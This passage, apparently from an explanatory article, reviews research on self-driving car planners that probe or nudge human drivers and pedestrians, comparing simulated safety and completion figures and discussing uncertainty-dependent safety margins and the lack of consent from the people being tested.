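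The car then used what it had learned to influence the driver. It slowed down and blocked the lane until the driver moved to the faster lane, which raised the driver's speed by about 20 per cent. The method does not require the influence to benefit the driver, and safety was again only a weighted term in the score.

In September 2026, Zhu, Qi and colleagues published *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving*, which drops the information bonus. Their planner considers two types of driver. If the planner's car is ahead in the neighbouring lane, a cautious driver aims to go slower than it, and an aggressive driver aims to go faster. Like Carmel and Markovitch's look-ahead, the planner splits the future into branches and updates its belief in each. To limit computation, it samples the other drivers' reactions over only the next two time steps, then extends each branch without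 further splitting.

In one simulated episode, the car is on a ramp and reaches the merging point at about the same time as a driver on the main road. At 0.8 seconds the car accelerates to test the driver, although this takes it away from its preferred speed. The driver yields, the car's belief about the driver shifts to "cautious", and at 5.2 seconds the car merges ahead without braking. In a simulated roundabout, the car probes a driver in the lane it needs for its exit. If the driver does not yield, the car goes round again.

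These episodes show that probing can emerge from planning alone, but not how often it ends badly. The simulated drivers follow the planner's own driver model, so one of its two hypotheses about them is always right. The safety distance is a soft constraint, which the planner can violate at a heavy penalty, because a hard constraint might leave it with no plan that works for every sampled reaction. The controller is too slow for a real car. On a simulated highway, a neural network settles about three quarters of the lane and position choices in advance, which makes planning 2.5 times as fast, but most plans still take 0.3 to 0.65 seconds and the car needs a new one every 0.2 seconds.

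### Planning for someone who misleads the car

A driver who knows that the car is testing them could respond in a misleading way. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) accounts for this possibility. In its main example, a car does not know whether a person crossing the road is on foot or riding a Segway, a self-balancing scooter. A pedestrian can cross in either direction at up to 2 metres per second, while a Segway rider can cross in only one direction but at up to 8 metres per second.

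The car's assumed action set contains everything that could be done by any type the car believes has a probability of at least ε. With ε at 0.2, a car that is 90 per cent sure it has met a pedestrian stops guarding against the Segway's speed. If an excluded type's probability rises back to ε, its actions return to the set. This method relies on what Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis, which is that the person never does anything that only an excluded type could do.

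The state of the game, z, combines the physical state x with the car's belief b. Leaving out the destination and the sensor noise, its value is

V(z) = min { g(x), max min V(z′) },

where g(x) is the current safety margin. The car chooses its action to make the next state's value V(z′) as large as possible, and the person chooses from the assumed action set to make it as small as possible. If V(z) is at least zero, the car can stay safe for as long as the inference hypothesis holds.

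Because z′ includes the updated belief, the car's plan accounts for how its belief will change and for attempts to manipulate it. In one simulated trial, the person alternated between pedestrian-like and Segway-like moves to hide their type. The car steered left, which prompted the person to move in a direction that a Segway rider could not. The car then passed safely on the right. Here too, the car probed without any bonus for gaining information.

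A computer can solve a simplified version of this game exactly. For the full version, Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two neural networks against each other. One drove the car towards its destination, and the other moved the person to cause a failure. At every step, the simulator updated the car's belief with the inference method the car would use on the road, and limited the person to the assumed set of actions.

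The table shows the percentage of 1,000 simulated trials in which the car hit the person or left the road. The first comparison method guards against only the most likely type, and the second guards against all types currently above the threshold. Neither plans for changes in the belief. The third guards against every type at all times.

| Person's behaviour | Likeliest type | Types above threshold | Every type | Deception Game |
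|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, within the inference hypothesis | 40.7 | 31.2 | 22.3 | 5.7 |
| Hostile, free to break it | 62.5 | 51.3 | 8.1 | 36.4 |
| Heading for a goal, with some randomness | 10.3 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.5 |

The Deception Game car almost never failed with a person who was simply trying to get somewhere. But when a hostile person could break the inference hypothesis, it failed more than four times as often as the car that ignored its belief. The car that guarded against every type was too cautious to be useful. It failed or timed out in about 84 per cent of trials with the two hostile people and 55 per cent with the ordinary one.

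Even within the hypothesis, it failed in 5.7 per cent of trials, because approximating the policy with neural networks removes the theoretical guarantee. The exactly solved version never failed within the hypothesis and failed in 3.3 per cent of trials outside it.

### A margin that depends on uncertainty

The Deception Game adjusts what the car guards against. Another approach adjusts how much room it keeps, using a barrier function h that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. An example is the gap between two cars minus the smallest acceptable gap. At each step, the controller may choose only actions for which

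hₜ₊₁ ≥ (1 − γ)hₜ,

where γ is between 0 and 1. If h is 10 metres, a γ of 0.08 allows it to fall to 9.2 metres in the next step, and a γ of 0.55 allows 4.5. Each step can use up only part of the remaining margin, so h never becomes negative if the car's predictions are right.

Since predictions can be wrong, some controllers also limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost across the worst fraction α of outcomes. Suppose a planner simulates 20 outcomes of a nudge. Eighteen have a cost of 0, one ends in hard braking with a cost of 10, and one ends in a crash with a cost of 100. The average cost is 5.5, but with α at 10 per cent, the CVaR is the average of the two worst outcomes, which is 55. A limit of 6 on expected cost would allow the nudge, while a limit of 50 on CVaR would forbid it.

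Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026), in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, applied a CVaR limit to probing. In 500 simulations of each scenario, their car completed 96 per cent of lane merges and 94 per cent of crossings at an intersection without signals. The best of three earlier planners completed 92 and 88 per cent. The car merged in about 2 seconds, compared with 4.7 to 6.8 for the others, and kept an average gap of 7.6 metres, compared with 8.1 to 9.8. Some runs in dense, fast traffic ended in crashes because the probes failed to reveal an aggressive driver.

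The probes were also meant to influence the other driver. At the intersection, the car inched forward, signalling that it was going first, and the other driver yielded. This shows that the driver gives way under pressure, but not what the driver would have done without the probe.

In November 2026, Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu made the margin itself depend on the car's uncertainty in *When to Probe and When to Act*. One unknown number describes how aggressive the driver is. The car estimates it with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements, which also supplies a variance P for the estimate. The barrier function is

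h = CVaR − (m + κP).

Here, CVaR is the average of the worst 5 per cent of predicted safety margins, so a higher value is safer. The minimum margin is m, and κ sets how much extra room the car must keep to allow for uncertainty about the driver.

If the predicted margin follows a normal distribution, its CVaR is the mean minus 2.06 standard deviations. Suppose the mean is 4 metres and both m and κ are 1. Before a probe, the standard deviation is 1 metre and P is 1, so h is 1.94 − 2 = −0.06 and the car has to regain some margin. If the probe reduces the standard deviation to 0.5 metres and P to 0.1, h becomes 2.97 − 1.1 = 1.87. The car may now go ahead, although the expected gap is still 4 metres. A lower P also raises γ, which lets the car use up its margin faster.

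The planner also penalises uncertainty about the driver, so the car probes early and probes less once it has little left to learn. The barrier is soft, so the planner can breach it but incurs a penalty.

Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu compared their controller with four others in 500 simulations per scenario. D-MPPI and ID-SMPC also use dual control, AIG-MPC probes with fixed safety limits, and RA-MPPI limits CVaR without probing. The figures are percentages of runs.

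| Controller | Merges completed | Merge collisions | Crossings completed | Crossing collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive margin | 94.6 | 1.2 | 93.2 | 1.4 |
| D-MPPI | 92.6 | 1.4 | 91.6 | 1.6 |
| ID-SMPC | 91.4 | 1.6 | 90.4 | 1.6 |
| AIG-MPC | 86.6 | 3.0 | 84.4 | 3.2 |
| RA-MPPI | 85.6 | 3.2 | 82.6 | 3.8 |

The new controller had the fewest collisions, but it had only one fewer than D-MPPI in each scenario (six against seven, and seven against eight). D-MPPI was also faster, even though it used its originally published settings while the other three comparison controllers were tuned for these tests. The new controller's advantage over RA-MPPI, which had 16 and 19 collisions, is much clearer.

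### Does more certainty justify a smaller margin?

Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu also tested simpler versions of their controller, varying the driver's aggressiveness, the quality of the sensors and the car's initial uncertainty.

| Version | Completed | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | 78.4% | 5.6% | 5.0 s |
| Fixed CVaR margin | 86.7% | 0.5% | 7.9 s |
| Probing without an adaptive margin | 88.2% | 2.1% | 6.2 s |
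| Full controller | 92.9% | 0.9% | 5.6 s |

The version with a fixed margin was the safest. For every 1,000 manoeuvres, the full controller completed 62 more than that version but had about four more collisions. Shrinking the margin as certainty grows therefore made the controller faster and more likely to complete a manoeuvre, but somewhat less safe, even in simulations that suited the method.

The trade could be worse on a real road, because a low variance does not mean that the model of the driver is right. The Kalman filter calculates P from the sensor noise and the positions of the vehicles, without using how far the driver's behaviour departed from the prediction. Since the method assumes that the driver's character never changes, P can only stay the same or fall. The car can therefore become more certain about a driver who fits none of its assumptions, as with the confident but wrong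 posteriors described earlier.

Suppose the estimate of a driver's aggressiveness starts at 0 with a variance of 1, and each observation measures aggressiveness directly with a variance of 1. A cooperative driver at −0.5 becomes annoyed after nine observations and switches to +0.5. After nine more, the estimate is back at about 0 and its variance P has fallen from 0.10 to 0.05. The car now keeps a smaller margin than before the switch, although its estimate is off by more than twice the calculated standard deviation. The controller's performance guarantees exclude this case because they assume that the variance accurately measures the error.

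Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, explain when confidence may loosen a safety limit. Under the conditions the safety check was designed for, every permitted setting is safe and confidence affects only speed. Under other conditions, loosening the limit is safe only if confidence happens to be low wherever the safety check is wrong.

They tested this on a simulated racing car, using its confidence in its own driving to set γ. When they secretly made the track slippery, a fixed γ of 0.55 led to 10 crashes in 60 laps. A fixed γ of 0.08 caused none. The adjustable γ also caused none and was half a second faster per lap. But the car could not sense that the track was slippery. Its confidence fell at sharp corners because it had never trained on them, and grip also mattered most there. On a slippery but familiar bend, the car could have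 stayed confident and kept the looser limit.

Some methods rely less on the car's own confidence. The Deception Game keeps unlikely types under consideration. In one trial, the car began with a 92 per cent belief that the person would not cross, but it avoided a collision because other destinations regained probability as the person moved. A planner that had permanently ruled out those destinations hit the person. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) sets the margin from the measured differences between predicted and true barrier values in simulated encounters.

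In *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, Hu (2026) tests a trained safety filter from many random starting points and certifies it only where the car's inference is likely to be reliable. A set of 299 runs without a failure gives 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of such starts would fail. Both methods learn about errors from simulated people, so their assurances extend to real people only if real people behave like the simulated ones.

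### The people on the other side of the test

None of these controllers has been tested in real traffic. Apart from the eight volunteers in the 2016 simulator study, the other drivers and pedestrians were programs or replayed recordings. Most experiments involved only two agents. Zhu, Qi and colleagues included several drivers but ignored how those drivers affect one another. If a car nudges into a lane and makes the driver there brake, a third car may hit that driver from behind. A two-vehicle simulation would count the probe as a success because it doesn't include the third car.

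Most of the planners also assume that a driver's character stays the same throughout an encounter. Sadigh and colleagues warned in 2016 that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when probed, and that people might not accept such tests at all, but their study did not examine either possibility. If every car in a fleet probed drivers, this could also change how people treat autonomous cars in general, an effect that would not be visible in a single encounter.

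Unlike the volunteers, who knew they were in an experiment, a driver on a public road would not know that a car was testing them and could not refuse. The car and its passengers get most of the benefit if the driver yields, but both vehicles share the danger if the driver does not. A CVaR limit reduces that danger, but the driver has no say in how much risk is acceptable.
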